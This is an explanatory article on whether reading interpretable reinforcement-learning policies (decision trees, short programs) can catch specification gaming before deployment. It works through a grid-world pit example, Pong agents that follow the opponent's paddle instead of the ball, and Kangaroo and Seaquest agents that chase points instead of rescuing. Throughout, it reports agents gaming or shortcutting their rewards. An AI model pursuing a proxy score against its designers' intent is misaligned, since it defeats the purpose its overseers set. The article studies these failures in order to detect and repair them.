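# Reading learned rules to detect specification gaming before deployment

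## What a readable rule is and what it means to catch a fault by reading it

Specification gaming, which many researchers call reward hacking, is behavior that scores well on the objective a designer wrote down but defeats the designer's purpose. In a typical case described in *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and they rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm earned the reward by flipping the red block upside down instead. Krakovna and colleagues had gathered around 60 such cases by 2020. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents 26 accounts of AI systems surprising their developers, many of which also describe specification gaming.

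Developers usually discover specification gaming by watching the system run. Nobody can follow a neural network's numerical weights line by line, but some learned systems take the form of a short decision tree, a list of rules or a small program, which a person can read before deployment. In principle, the reader could spot an exploit in the rules, much as a lawyer spots a loophole in a contract. How often this works in practice is an empirical question, and answering it requires definitions because people use both "fault" and "found by reading" to mean several different things.

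### Reinforcement learning in brief

Reinforcement learning trains a system, called the agent, by trial and error. At each step, the agent is in some state, such as a position on a map, and takes an action, such as moving left. The environment then moves the agent to a new state and returns a number called the reward. Designers write the reward function that computes this number. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state.

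Training searches for a policy with a high expected return, meaning the total reward the policy earns on average over a run. Later rewards usually count for less. In symbols, the value of a policy π is

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, E averages over chance events, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 10 that arrives on the eighth step is worth 10 × 0.95⁷ at the start, or about 6.98.

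### When the reward is wrong

Designers write a reward function to express what they want in numbers, and they can get it wrong. The function they write is usually called the proxy reward, while the true reward would measure what they actually want. The reward is misspecified when the policy with the highest proxy reward is not the one the designers wanted.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, sort reward errors into three kinds, using road traffic as an example. A city that wants to reduce both commuting time and carbon emissions might give emissions too little weight. It might measure congestion by average speed when it cares about commuting time. Or it might monitor only the highways and so push congestion onto local streets. They built nine flawed rewards across four simulated environments, and in five of the nine cases the true reward fell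 as training raised the flawed one. In one of the five, the policy controlled cars merging onto a highway, and the flawed reward was average speed. Small neural networks learned to merge the cars. Larger ones learned to stop them on the ramp, which kept the many cars on the highway moving fast but left the passengers on the ramp stuck.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, supply the formal version. Take two reward functions, with values J₁ and J₂, and a set of policies. The pair of reward functions is hackable if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

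J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

The two reward functions rank these policies in opposite orders. If one is the true reward and the other is the proxy, some change of policy raises the proxy score and makes the outcome worse.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic alone earns 1 and cleaning the other two rooms earns 0, but the owner values those outcomes at 1 and 2. This reversal makes the pair of reward functions hackable. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom but omits the kitchen, no such reversal exists. Small differences in the numbers can matter too. A proxy that gives 1 for every room is safe when the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the proxy becomes hackable, because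 it scores the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone, while the owner values them at 2.5 and 3.

Skalse and colleagues also prove that hackability is very hard to avoid. If the agent may randomize freely among its actions, two reward functions avoid it only when they rank all policies identically or when one of them rates every policy the same. The result is weaker for policies that always take the same action in the same state, as a plain decision tree does. With finitely many states and actions, there are only finitely many such policies, and the paper proves that some imperfect but unhackable proxy exists for any finite set. However, *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, a web summary by one of the paper's authors, explains that such proxies come from changing the true reward very slightly, and expresses doubt that they help in practice.

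A reward can be hackable without leading to any hacking, because the definition requires only that a bad exchange of policies exists somewhere, even if training never reaches it. The definition also counts reversals that would worry nobody. A policy that solved climate change would score badly on washing dishes, for example, but Skalse and colleagues remark that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to find such a policy. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a less strict definition. It starts from a reference policy, such as ordinary human driving, and a proxy that correlates with the true reward under that policy. The proxy is hackable if the policy that maximizes it earns less true reward than the reference policy.

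### When the reward is right and the rule is wrong

An agent can also learn the wrong thing from a faultless reward. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder conditions, such as the real world. Such a rule works in training because some cue happens to coincide with what matters. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives the example of a game in which the agent earns a reward if and only if it collects a coin. In training the coin was always at the end of the level, and the agent learned to go there.

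In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) study agents that stay competent while pursuing the wrong goal. One of their agents collected apples in a small grid world where monsters chased it, and it could pick up shields for protection. They trained it on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step episodes the monsters were soon gone, but the agent kept collecting shields and collected fewer apples as a result, even though it had never been rewarded for collecting shields. Training on 100-step episodes fixed this, because the agent then encountered situations without monsters.

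Shortcuts and misspecified rewards look different to someone reading a policy. A shortcut appears as a condition that tests the wrong thing, such as the distance to the end of the level instead of the distance to the coin. When the reward is misspecified, every condition may make sense as a way to raise the score, so the reader has to ask whether the score rewards the intended behavior. More varied training can remove a shortcut, but a misspecified reward needs rewriting. A system can have both faults at once.

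### One behavior, two causes

Even an expert can easily mistake the cause of a fault in a small grid world. *Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) presents a teaching tool in which students train an agent on a five-by-five grid and may edit the rewards. Cells are written as (row, column), counting from zero. The agent starts at the top left, (0,0), and should reach the goal at the bottom right, (4,4). Cells (1,3) and (3,1) are pits, which end the episode, and cells (1,1) and (2,3) are walls. The agent receives +10 for reaching the goal, −10 for entering a pit, and −0.1 for every other step. The discount factor is 0.95.

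One student changes the pit reward from −10 to +5, and another sets it to +20. In both cases the agent learns to walk into a pit, which looks like reward hacking, but only the +20 case is reward hacking.

The arithmetic is short enough to do by hand. The best route to the goal takes eight steps, seven of which cost 0.1 each before the last one pays 10. After discounting, the costs come to 0.60 and the prize to 6.98, so the route is worth 6.38. The nearest pit is four steps away. If it pays R, the route to it is worth 0.857R − 0.285. The two routes are equally good when R is 7.774, the same threshold that Jueng found by numerical search. (The threshold depends on the discount. If later rewards counted in full, the pit would have to pay 9.6.)

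| Reward for entering a pit | Value of the route to the pit | Value of the route to the goal | Best policy under the written reward | Where the trained agent went |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 (default) | −8.86 | 6.38 | Goal | Goal |
| +5 | 4.00 | 6.38 | Goal | Pit, in 10 of 10 training runs |
| +20 | 16.86 | 6.38 | Pit | Pit, in 10 of 10 training runs |

At +20 the agent does exactly what the reward favors, but the reward is wrong. At +5 the agent fails even by its own training reward, since it gets 4.00 when 6.38 is available. Jueng attributes this to exploration. The pit is close to the start and ends the episode, so the agent rarely reaches the goal, and its estimates never come to reflect the goal's higher value. Every training episode at +5 ended in a pit. More exploration would help the +5 agent but would only reinforce the +20 agent's choice. Jueng reports first misreading the +5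 case as reward hacking.

The example also shows why the choice of definition matters. Pacing back and forth between two safe cells forever earns −0.1 a step, or −2 in total, under both the +5 reward and the default reward, which represents what the designer wants. Walking into the pit is worth 4.00 under the +5 reward and −8.86 under the default, so the two rewards rank these behaviors in opposite orders. The +5 reward is therefore hackable by the definition of Skalse and colleagues, although its best policy is the intended one. It is also misspecified by the definition in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey that counts any failure to preserve the true order of preference. The narrower definition, under which a reward is misspecified only if its best policy is not the intended one, separates the +5 case from the +20 case, so it is more useful to someone deciding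 what to repair.

### Reading a four-line policy

Jueng's agent stores its policy as a table with a number for every action in every cell. A decision tree can express a route to the pit more briefly:

```
if column < 3:
    go right
else:
    go down
```

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. To read it, a person starts with a state, answers the questions from the top to find the action, then works out the next state and repeats. The agent begins in column 0. Since 0 is less than 3, it goes right, and it does so twice more until it reaches (0,3). Since 3 is not less than 3, it then goes down into (1,3), which is a pit. If the 3 in the rule were a 4, the agent would walk along the top row to the corner and down the right-hand side to the goal.

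The word "pit" appears nowhere in the tree, so a reader would see nothing wrong without the map. The map makes the fall obvious, but the reader still can't tell why the agent learned it, because training would produce the same four lines at +5 and at +20. Finding the cause requires the reward function and the calculation above.

Reading the tree also shows that it never tests the row. An agent placed at (1,0) would go right, bump into the wall at (1,1), stay in column 0 and push against the wall forever. The repaired tree with the 4 has the same defect. Ordinary runs never reveal it because the agent always starts at (0,0).

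All this depends on the tree being small. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) point out in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* that one can always trace which rules led a tree to an action, but a deep tree is not interpretable if people cannot carry out the computation themselves. Ringer and Tokic (2026) likewise ask in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* that a policy be compact enough to read and simulate. They prune trees that start with up to 1,024 leaves, which are end points that each give an action. For the standard exercise of balancing a pole on a cart, they get down to six leaves. They measure readability by the number of leaves but concede that this is a rough measure, since a larger tree with clear conditions may be easier to follow than a small one with obscure conditions.

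A readable policy can be trained directly or copied from another model. *Temporally Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees* (2026) trains a tree directly by reinforcement learning. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) uses distillation: it trains a neural network to control an electricity grid, then fits a tree to the network's choices. If the operator deploys the tree, the reader has inspected the policy that will run. If the operator deploys the network and keeps the tree as an explanation, the tree is only indirect evidence about the network. That evidence is only as good as the tree's fidelity, the share of situations in which it chooses as the network does. In either case, a readable policy can still be unsafe. The power-grid study recommends its tree as easy to inspect, but it reports an overload spike under the tree's control in one scenario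 and does not call the tree a safety-certified system.

### What counts as a catch

"We looked at the policy and found the problem" can describe a real discovery or a foregone conclusion. Four conditions separate the two.

The reader has to notice the fault, which means pointing to a condition or an action and saying what is wrong with it. General unease about a policy isn't enough to act on.

The reader must also not have known of the fault beforehand. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, show how much this condition matters. They imagine an engineer who receives a network for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and does not know that it relies on a hospital tag printed on the images. To study this situation, they planted tags, stripes and blurred backgrounds in training images so that networks came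 to depend on them. They then tried several methods of explanation, including saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affected a decision. Some methods could pick out a visible signal when the investigator knew what to look for, but none reliably revealed a signal the investigator did not know about. This result does not carry over directly to short trees, which are much simpler than neural networks, but the condition still applies. A researcher who already knows that a game's reward is flawed, and then finds the flaw reflected in a tree, has shown that the tree can display the fault, but not whether a newcomer would have seen it.

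The reader must then be able to confirm the suspicion, because an odd-looking condition may do no harm. Adebayo and colleagues checked their networks by adding the planted signal to images that lacked it and counting how often the answer switched to the class that went with the signal. They classed a network as dependent on the signal if the share of switched answers was above 0.85, and as normal if the share was below 0.1 for every signal. In the grid world, running the tree confirms that the agent falls into the pit, and computing the best policy confirms the cause.

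Finally, all of this has to happen before the system goes into use. Most research systems never do, so the nearest equivalent for them is that the reader saw the fault before anyone had watched the agent commit it. If researchers first saw the fault on screen and later located it in the code, reading explained the fault but didn't catch it. Such an explanation is valuable for repairs but is weaker evidence that reading works as a safeguard.

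A reader can miss a real fault, as someone without the map would miss the one in the four-line tree, or raise a false alarm by reporting a fault that is not there. The (1,0) defect is a real fault if the agent may start anywhere, but harmless if it always starts in the corner. Strangeness alone is a poor sign of error. When AlphaGo played move 37 against Lee Sedol in 2016, some Go players thought the operator had made a mistake, as AlphaGo developer David Silver recalls in the collection by Dharna and colleagues, but the move helped win the game. A reader who objects to every policy will miss no faults, so any count of successful catches needs a count of false alarms beside it.

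The natural comparison for reading is behavioral testing, which means running the system, often in altered conditions, and judging it by what it does. Shah and colleagues tested an agent that had learned to visit colored spheres in the right order alongside an expert bot. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed the new bot and accumulated penalties, even though it could observe them. The test exposed a rule of "follow the partner" without anyone reading the agent's policy. In the grid world, a single run from the usual start reveals the pit, and 20 runs, one from each cell where an agent can stand and move, also reveal the wall problem. Larger systems have far too many states to test this way, so the tester must guess which conditions are worth changing, and a readable policy may suggest some.

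## Pong: a decision tree that followed the opponent's paddle

In Pong, the agent moves the right-hand paddle up and down, and a program built into the game moves the left-hand one. Each side tries to send the ball past the other's paddle, and the first to score 21 points wins. The agent receives a reward of +1 for each point it wins and −1 for each point it loses, so its total reward for a complete game is between −21 and +21.

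Pong's reward is sound, because anyone who trains an agent on the game wants it to win points. But Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found agents that scored well by a shortcut, positioning their paddle based on the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. The researchers noticed this while following a path through a decision tree, then altered the game to check it.

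### How the readable agent works

The agents are Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents, or SCoBots. A concept bottleneck is a stage in a model that lets information through only as quantities with a human name, such as an object's position or color. Building a SCoBot takes four steps:

1. The agent receives a list of the objects on the screen. For each object, the list gives its kind, its current and previous coordinates, its size, its color and its orientation.
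2. Fixed formulas turn the list into relations, such as the vertical distance between two objects or the speed of one. People choose these formulas in advance.
3. A small neural network, with two layers of 64 units, learns by reinforcement learning to choose actions from these numbers. Training lasts 20 million frames.
4. An algorithm called VIPER distills the network into a decision tree, which then plays the game.

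Every test in the finished tree therefore concerns something a person can picture, such as how far the paddle is above the ball. The tree relies heavily on the formulas in step 2 because it tests one number at a time, so without them it would need many tests just to approximate a distance that a neural network can calculate from two coordinates by itself. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the relations, the trees did worse in six of the nine Atari games tested.

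An object detector trained on images could supply the list in step 1, but to save computation, the researchers used OCAtari, a tool that reads object positions from the game's memory almost without error.

They also trained ordinary deep networks that saw only the screen. On Pong, the SCoBots averaged 17.2 points and the deep networks 16.4. A human reference player scores 14.6 and random play −20.7, so neither average gave any sign of a fault.

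### The path through the tree

To explain a decision, Delfosse and colleagues take one moment of a game and highlight the tests that led the tree to its action. In their skiing example, the tree steers right because the skier is more than 15 pixels from the left-hand flag, which looks sensible. In the Pong example, the decision depended mainly on the vertical distance between the agent's paddle and the opponent's, and hardly at all on the ball's position.

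The agent was winning by about 21 to 4 while following the opponent's paddle, even though that paddle is on the far side of the screen and the agent's own paddle has to meet the ball. The researchers then looked more closely at the opponent and saw that its paddle follows the ball's height with a small delay. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) describes the opponent's rule, which is to move down when the ball is below its paddle and up when the ball is above.

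To measure the link, Delfosse and colleagues had an agent play at random for 100,000 frames and recorded both heights every tenth frame. The Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, was 99.6%. The Spearman and Kendall correlations, which compare only the order of the values, were 99.5% and 96.4%.

An agent that lines up with the opponent's paddle also lines up with the ball almost all the time. The paddle and ball are out of line when a steep shot outruns the opponent, but by then the ball is traveling away from the agent and about to score, so the agent loses no points by following the paddle.

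It is less clear why training favored the paddle when the list also included the ball. Delfosse and colleagues point out that the ball flickers on the screen, which could make the paddle a more reliable cue. This explanation seems to fit the deep networks better than the tree, because the tree's inputs came from the game's memory.

The evidence was still weak. A path shows how the tree decided at one moment, and the tree may follow other branches at other moments. The two inputs were also so similar that the copying algorithm could reproduce the network's choices about equally well with either, so the copied tree may not show which one the network relied on. The path justified a suspicion, which the researchers could test by breaking the link between the paddle and the ball.

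### Hiding and freezing the opponent

They took agents trained on ordinary Pong and, without further training, put them into two altered versions. In NoEnemy the opponent is invisible but plays as before. In LazyEnemy the opponent returns the ball and then stands still until the agent has hit it back, according to *HackAtari* (2024), which describes the collection of altered Atari games that includes it. Blüml and colleagues explain that the game's source code is not public, so the alteration changes the game's memory as it runs. Whenever the stored horizontal speed shows the ball moving toward the agent, the program overwrites the opponent's vertical position with its previous value.

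In NoEnemy, the SCoBots and the deep networks both fell to about the level of random play. Delfosse and colleagues report that the deep agent failed even to catch the ball.

An agent might also fail against a changed opponent because it had learned only to exploit a weakness in the original one. *Does DQN really learn?* (2022) describes how a standard agent perfects a "kill shot" toward the top or bottom of the court that the built-in opponent cannot return. NoEnemy helps rule out this explanation because the invisible opponent has the same weakness, so an agent that could find the ball should have kept winning.

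The deep networks might still fail only because they never saw a screen with a missing paddle in training. LazyEnemy addresses this doubt by keeping the opponent visible. The only change is that the opponent's paddle no longer follows the ball while the agent has to get into position.

Blüml and colleagues later tested deep networks trained with six methods on LazyEnemy. The scores below are averages over the middle half of game results, which limits the influence of unusually high or low ones.

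| Training method | Ordinary Pong | LazyEnemy |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| MDQN | 20 | −16 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |

Five of the six went from winning to losing heavily. IMPALA was weaker to begin with, but its score dropped little, and its two 95% confidence intervals overlap (7 to 11 in ordinary Pong, 1 to 10 in LazyEnemy). The shortcut is therefore common among deep networks but not universal.

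The shortcut arose because the opponent's paddle was a legitimate source of information during training. It was always visible and followed the ball, and nothing in the reward indicated that this might change. Whether the shortcut counts as a fault depends on where the agent will play. LazyEnemy is hardly a harder game, however, since the opponent moves less. In the study by Blüml and colleagues, people who had practised the ordinary game for 10 to 15 minutes scored higher in LazyEnemy than in the ordinary game.

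### Saliency maps that looked sound

Saliency maps, a common tool for inspecting deep networks, had shown no sign of a problem. For networks trained with PPO and DQN, the maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, which are all the moving objects in the game. A viewer could reasonably conclude that the agent tracks the ball and its own paddle and aims past the opponent.

The saliency maps correctly highlighted the opponent's paddle, which did affect the decision, but a saliency map does not show how the network uses what it highlights. The map would highlight that paddle whether the network was aiming past the opponent or using the opponent to locate the ball. The path through the decision tree contained a comparison of the two paddles' heights, which was odd enough to investigate.

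*Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) had earlier used saliency maps to study a different Pong agent, which beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time. As the ball approached, the maps showed little besides the agent's own paddle, and the ball became prominent only after the agent had played its kill shot. The paper infers that the agent exploits the game's determinism and has little need to watch the ball or the opponent, because both move by fixed rules. This may be true of that agent, but it would not lead anyone to suspect that an agent was using the opponent's paddle to find the ball.

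### Repairing the policy

Because a SCoBot's inputs are a list of named objects, its developers can delete the misleading one. Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the list, along with some other inputs they considered unnecessary, and trained a new agent in under six hours. The new agent averaged 17.5 in ordinary Pong, about the same as before, and could also play NoEnemy. It won with steep shots that the opponent struggled to reach, so it didn't need the opponent's position.

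An extra reward for keeping the paddle level with the ball also kept agents from relying on the opponent. Delfosse and colleagues had introduced it to speed up learning, because an agent that starts with random moves needs about 2,230 steps on average to win a point. The extra reward cut this to about 820 steps.

Kohler and colleagues repaired a Pong policy without any retraining. Their method, INTERPRETER, distills a trained network into a short Python program. The Pong program scores 15.5 and contains six tests. In rough paraphrase, it runs:

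```
if the ball is well below the paddle:
    if the ball is at the far left:            go up
    else if the ball is further below still:   go down
    else:                                      stay
else if the ball is in the left half:
    if the opponent is high or central:        go down
    else:                                      go up
else:
    if the ball and paddle meet two conditions: go up
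    else:                                       stay
```

The vertical distance between the agent's paddle and the ball has the most influence on the program's decisions, as one would hope. The opponent's paddle appears in only one test, which the program reaches only when the ball is in the left half of the court, away from the agent, so a reader might well dismiss it as a detail. The test is also puzzling because it moves the agent's paddle down when the opponent's is high, and the reason isn't clear from the program.

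Kohler and colleagues edited one line of the program, replacing the height of the opponent's paddle with the height of the ball. The edited program did as well as the original in ordinary Pong and avoided the drop in performance in the LazyEnemy variant. But they already knew of the shortcut from the work on SCoBots, so their edit is evidence that such a shortcut can be repaired, not that reading the program would have revealed it.

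In the same paper, Kohler and colleagues asked 19 machine learning practitioners to rate four Pong policies shown in different formats. One scale measured trust, defined as how well the rater could check that the agent chooses the right action for the right reasons. The INTERPRETER program received the highest ratings, and the version shown to participants included the opponent test. Participants were told that they need not read the policies carefully, and they were not asked to look for faults. The ratings therefore measure how checkable the program seemed and do not show whether anyone had checked it.

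### How much the reading contributed

Delfosse and colleagues report that a specific comparison in the tree first made them suspect the shortcut, before they had watched an agent fail because of it. Failures in the altered games then confirmed the suspicion. The researchers describe the shortcut as previously unknown, but a behavioral test had already exposed it in another version of Pong.

*Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (Neuwirth and Riley, 2021) describes a Pong agent meant to play against visitors at an interactive exhibit. Neuwirth and Riley wrote their own version of the game and trained the agent against a programmed opponent that always tracked the ball, as they noted the Atari opponent does. After about 6,000 rounds of training, the agent often won with the full 21 points. But it did no better than random play against people, or against an opponent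 that tracked the ball only when the ball was approaching and otherwise moved at random. Neuwirth and Riley suspected that the agent had been using the opponent's paddle as an extra sign of where the ball was.

Neuwirth and Riley also reasoned that an agent might not need the opponent's paddle as a cue if the ball were easier to see. With a ball 6 pixels across instead of 2, they trained an agent that outscored their others and could compete with a human player. This gives some support to the idea that agents rely on the paddle when the ball is hard to see.

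A behavioral test could therefore find the fault if the tester changed the opponent, but playing more games of ordinary Pong would not have helped. The tree gave Delfosse and colleagues a candidate cause before they saw any failure, so they could choose alterations that isolated it. Neuwirth and Riley, by contrast, saw a failure first and had to guess its cause.

This tree was learned under unusually good conditions for reading. The objects already had names, their positions were read from memory with almost no error, and the vertical distance between the paddles was one of the available relations, so the whole shortcut could fit into one test. A tree that worked directly on pixels would have no such test. Delfosse and colleagues also tried noisier inputs, with objects missing 5% of the time and positions off by a few pixels, and the agents still learned comparable policies in every game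 except Kangaroo. But these were the neural versions of the agents, so the experiment did not test how readable a tree would be under the same noise.

Following a single path through the tree also helped the researchers. The survey by Kohler and colleagues reproduces a SCoBots policy for Pong as a list of rules with dozens of conditions and thresholds such as −1.2444. The opponent appears throughout, often in combination with the ball. It would be much harder to see that the agent depended on the opponent's paddle by reading the whole list.

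The tree also didn't show what the deep networks had learned, because it copied a small network that worked from object positions, while the deep networks had learned separately from images. They might have learned to follow the ball, and the IMPALA result suggests that some networks largely do. Tests on altered games showed which agents depended on the opponent, and those tests would have been necessary even if the tree had been perfectly clear.

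Those tests now take little computing time. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds more than 45 Atari games in editable code, and users can choose a lazy opponent when they start Pong. Running trained agents through the altered versions of 15 games took two hours on a graphics processor. A developer can therefore test an agent against a frozen opponent without first reading the agent's policy, but someone has to think of that test.

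## Kangaroo and Seaquest: rules that served a badly chosen score

In Pong, the reward was sound, but the agent found a fragile way to earn it. In two other Atari games, Kangaroo and Seaquest, researchers blamed the reward itself, which is the game's score. Agents collected points while neglecting the rescue that is each game's goal.

### Kangaroo: fighting on the bottom floor

In Kangaroo, the player controls a mother kangaroo who starts on the lowest of four floors. Monkeys hold her joey captive on the top floor, and she can climb ladders, pick up fruit and punch monkeys. Delfosse and colleagues report that punching monkeys earns more in total than climbing to the joey, so agents tend to stay at the bottom and fight them.

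They illustrate this with a path through the decision tree of an unguided SCoBot, one trained on the game's score alone with all the available inputs. Although they could point to one odd comparison in the Pong path, they don't single out any condition in the Kangaroo path as wrong. They object that the behavior does not match the aim in the game's documentation.

To redirect the agent, they added a reward for progress toward the joey, which effectively specifies the route. The code checks which floor the kangaroo is on and rewards her for moving right on the lowest floor, left on the next, right on the one above and left at the top, with a smaller reward for moving upward.

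| Player | Average game score | Completes the level |
|---|---|---|
| Random play | 52 | |
| Deep network | 790 | No |
| Unguided SCoBot | 2,777 | No |
| Guided SCoBot | 4,050 | Yes, 100% |
| Human reference | 3,035 | |

The added reward may not be the only cause of the 100%. Delfosse and colleagues also removed the eight actions that combine a punch with a movement, so the guided agent could punch only while standing still, and they hid all but the nearest objects.

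The scores also complicate the diagnosis, because the guided agent earned more points than the unguided one. The unguided agent had therefore not found the best policy even by the game's own score. Its failure looks less like Jueng's +20 pit, where the reward did favor the wrong behavior, and more like the +5 pit, where training got stuck on an easy reward close to the start. Deep networks averaged 13,297 points on an older version of the benchmark, which does not randomly repeat the agent's actions. Fighting may earn the most points on that version, but the average doesn't show how the networks played.

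### Seaquest: what the game pays for a diver

In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine, shoots sharks and enemy submarines, and picks up divers before the oxygen runs out. Kohler and colleagues found that neither their neural network nor the program distilled from it brought collected divers back to the surface. They say this is because the game rewards killing enemies but not saving divers.

The Atari benchmark's documentation contradicts them. According to the Farama Foundation's *Seaquest* page, an enemy is worth 20 points at first and a rescued diver 50. Each time the player surfaces with six divers, the value of an enemy rises by 10, up to 90, and the value of a diver by 50, up to 1,000. The player also earns a bonus for leftover oxygen.

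*Graying the black box* (Zahavy, Baram and Mannor, 2016) describes a scoring rule that probably explains the disagreement. The game awards a bonus for divers only when the submarine surfaces with all six. If it surfaces with one to five, it gets fresh oxygen but no bonus, and if it surfaces with none, it loses a life. So Kohler and colleagues are right that picking up a diver earns nothing, and surfacing with just one earns nothing either.

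However, a full load of divers earns 6 × 50 = 300 points on the first delivery, 600 on the second and 1,500 on the fifth. Five deliveries earn 4,500 points from divers alone, as much as shooting 225 enemies at the starting value of 20 points. They also raise the value of every later enemy to 70 points. Over a long game the score rewards rescuing divers, and low scores suggest that agents are missing something. The unguided SCoBot averaged 1,055 points, compared with 20,182 for the human reference player.

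Zahavy and colleagues attribute the neglect to delayed reward. Shooting an enemy earns points immediately, while a delivery earns them only after a long sequence of correct moves. Discounting makes this worse. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Delfosse and colleagues used, a 300-point delivery 270 steps away is worth about 20 points (300 × 0.99²⁷⁰), the same as shooting one shark now.

The standard training method for the network that Zahavy and colleagues studied also clips rewards, limiting each one to the range from −1 to 1. A 1,000-point reward then counts the same as a 20-point shark. The agent therefore maximizes a different reward from the score, and the clipped reward can be misspecified even if the score is not. Clipping can't be the whole explanation, though, because Delfosse and colleagues trained without it and their agents still scored poorly.

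Seaquest is therefore a weaker example of a bad reward than Kohler and colleagues suggest. The best policy under the game's score probably rescues divers, so the score is probably not misspecified in the narrower sense.

### Reading the Seaquest program

The program that Kohler and colleagues print for Seaquest fits on a page. Before their edit, it can end in 13 places, and at 11 of them it fires a torpedo. Most of its tests compare the positions of the submarine, its torpedo, sharks and enemy submarines. Only two tests involve a diver, and both compare the diver's height with a shark's. No test checks the submarine's distance from a diver, the number of divers on board or the remaining oxygen.

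A reader who knows that the player should rescue divers can find the fault here, but this takes a different kind of reading from Pong. The program lacks conditions it should have, and a reader will notice they are missing only with some idea of what a good program would contain.

A condition can also be missing from a program for more than one reason. Kohler and colleagues point out that an agent cannot learn to act on the oxygen level if its list of objects omits it. The program looks the same whether the agent never received an input or received it but did not learn to use it.

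They discovered this partly by reading the rules. They ranked the inputs of some smaller programs by how much each affected the decisions, and saw that the top inputs for Seaquest and Kangaroo had nothing to do with divers or the joey. They then watched the agents play and saw them fighting sharks and monkeys. But they also cite earlier work by Delfosse and colleagues for the claim that Seaquest's reward is badly defined, so they had reason to look for this fault.

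### Why a faithful policy looks correct

If a policy maximizes the written reward, then in every situation it reaches, its action is at least as good by that reward as any alternative. A reader who checks the rules one at a time against the reward will therefore find no errors in the policy and will correctly approve each rule.

Comparing paddles in Pong looks strange even to a reader who fully accepts the reward, but a rule for punching a nearby monkey looks sensible if punches earn points. To object to the punching rule, the reader needs a statement of the aim that is independent of the reward.

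For Atari games, that statement usually comes from the manual, which can be ambiguous. Delfosse and colleagues rely on a description in which the mother kangaroo is trying to reach her joey. The Farama Foundation's *Kangaroo* page describes the object as scoring as many points as possible while rescuing the baby. An agent that punches monkeys on the bottom floor scores well but doesn't rescue the baby, so it meets only part of that objective.

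Someone watching Kangaroo might guess the aim without a manual, because the ladders lead up to a captive joey. A decision tree that tests coordinates contains fewer hints, so the stated aim matters more to a reader who has only the rules.

### What simpler checks would have found

Once someone has written down a game's aim, a program can check whether an agent achieves it without anyone having to read the agent's policy. *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (Emunds, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) took the aims of both games from their manuals and counted divers retrieved in Seaquest and platforms reached in Kangaroo, separately from the score. Conventional neural agents mostly shot enemies in Seaquest and dealt with threats in Kangaroo, and they did poorly on both measures.

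Watching the agent play would probably have been enough to reveal the problem. An observer who knows about the joey could see in one episode that the kangaroo never leaves the bottom floor, and a few more episodes would show whether it does this consistently. A developer who looked only at the score would have no reason to worry, because deep networks earned 13,297 points on the older version of Kangaroo, more than four times the human reference.

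Reading the scoring table could help with Kangaroo, where the large reward for each monkey would be a warning. It could mislead a developer with Seaquest, because divers look so valuable in the table that the developer might expect any well-trained agent to rescue them. The problem in Seaquest is the long delay before the agent receives those points.

In 2016, Zahavy and colleagues found that a deep network playing Seaquest neglected the divers, and they did not need a readable copy of the network to see it. They recorded 120,000 game states and mapped them so that states the network represented similarly lay close together, then colored the map by features such as oxygen and the number of divers. The network's estimate of future reward varied with the oxygen level and the number of enemies, but it did not rise when a diver was within reach or on board. The agent never explored the bottom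 of the screen or collected more than two divers, and it sometimes shot at them.

Finding either fault therefore did not require reading the rules. In Seaquest, though, reading them supported a more general conclusion and showed where the program could be changed. Watching the submarine shows only that it rescued nobody in the episodes observed, but the rules include none for approaching a diver or for surfacing with a full load, so any rescue would be an accident. This is true of the program, but not necessarily of the network behind it.

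### Editing the rule or correcting the reward

Kohler and colleagues repaired the Seaquest program by adding one rule at the top:

```
if diver_0.x > 0: return "UP"
```

The rule overrides every rule below it and is intended to send the submarine up once it has a diver. Using the rule required no retraining. The share of cases in which the agent saved at least one diver rose from 18.6% to 98.5%.

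The improvement looks smaller under the game's scoring rules, which give points for a rescue only when the submarine surfaces with six divers. A submarine that heads for the surface as soon as it has one diver will rarely, if ever, collect six. The edit directly serves the measure of success, which was saving at least one diver, but that measure can mean little. When the agent that Zahavy and colleagues studied had a diver, it kept shooting until its oxygen ran low and then surfaced to refill. It would have counted as saving a diver, although it was in effect using the diver to get more air.

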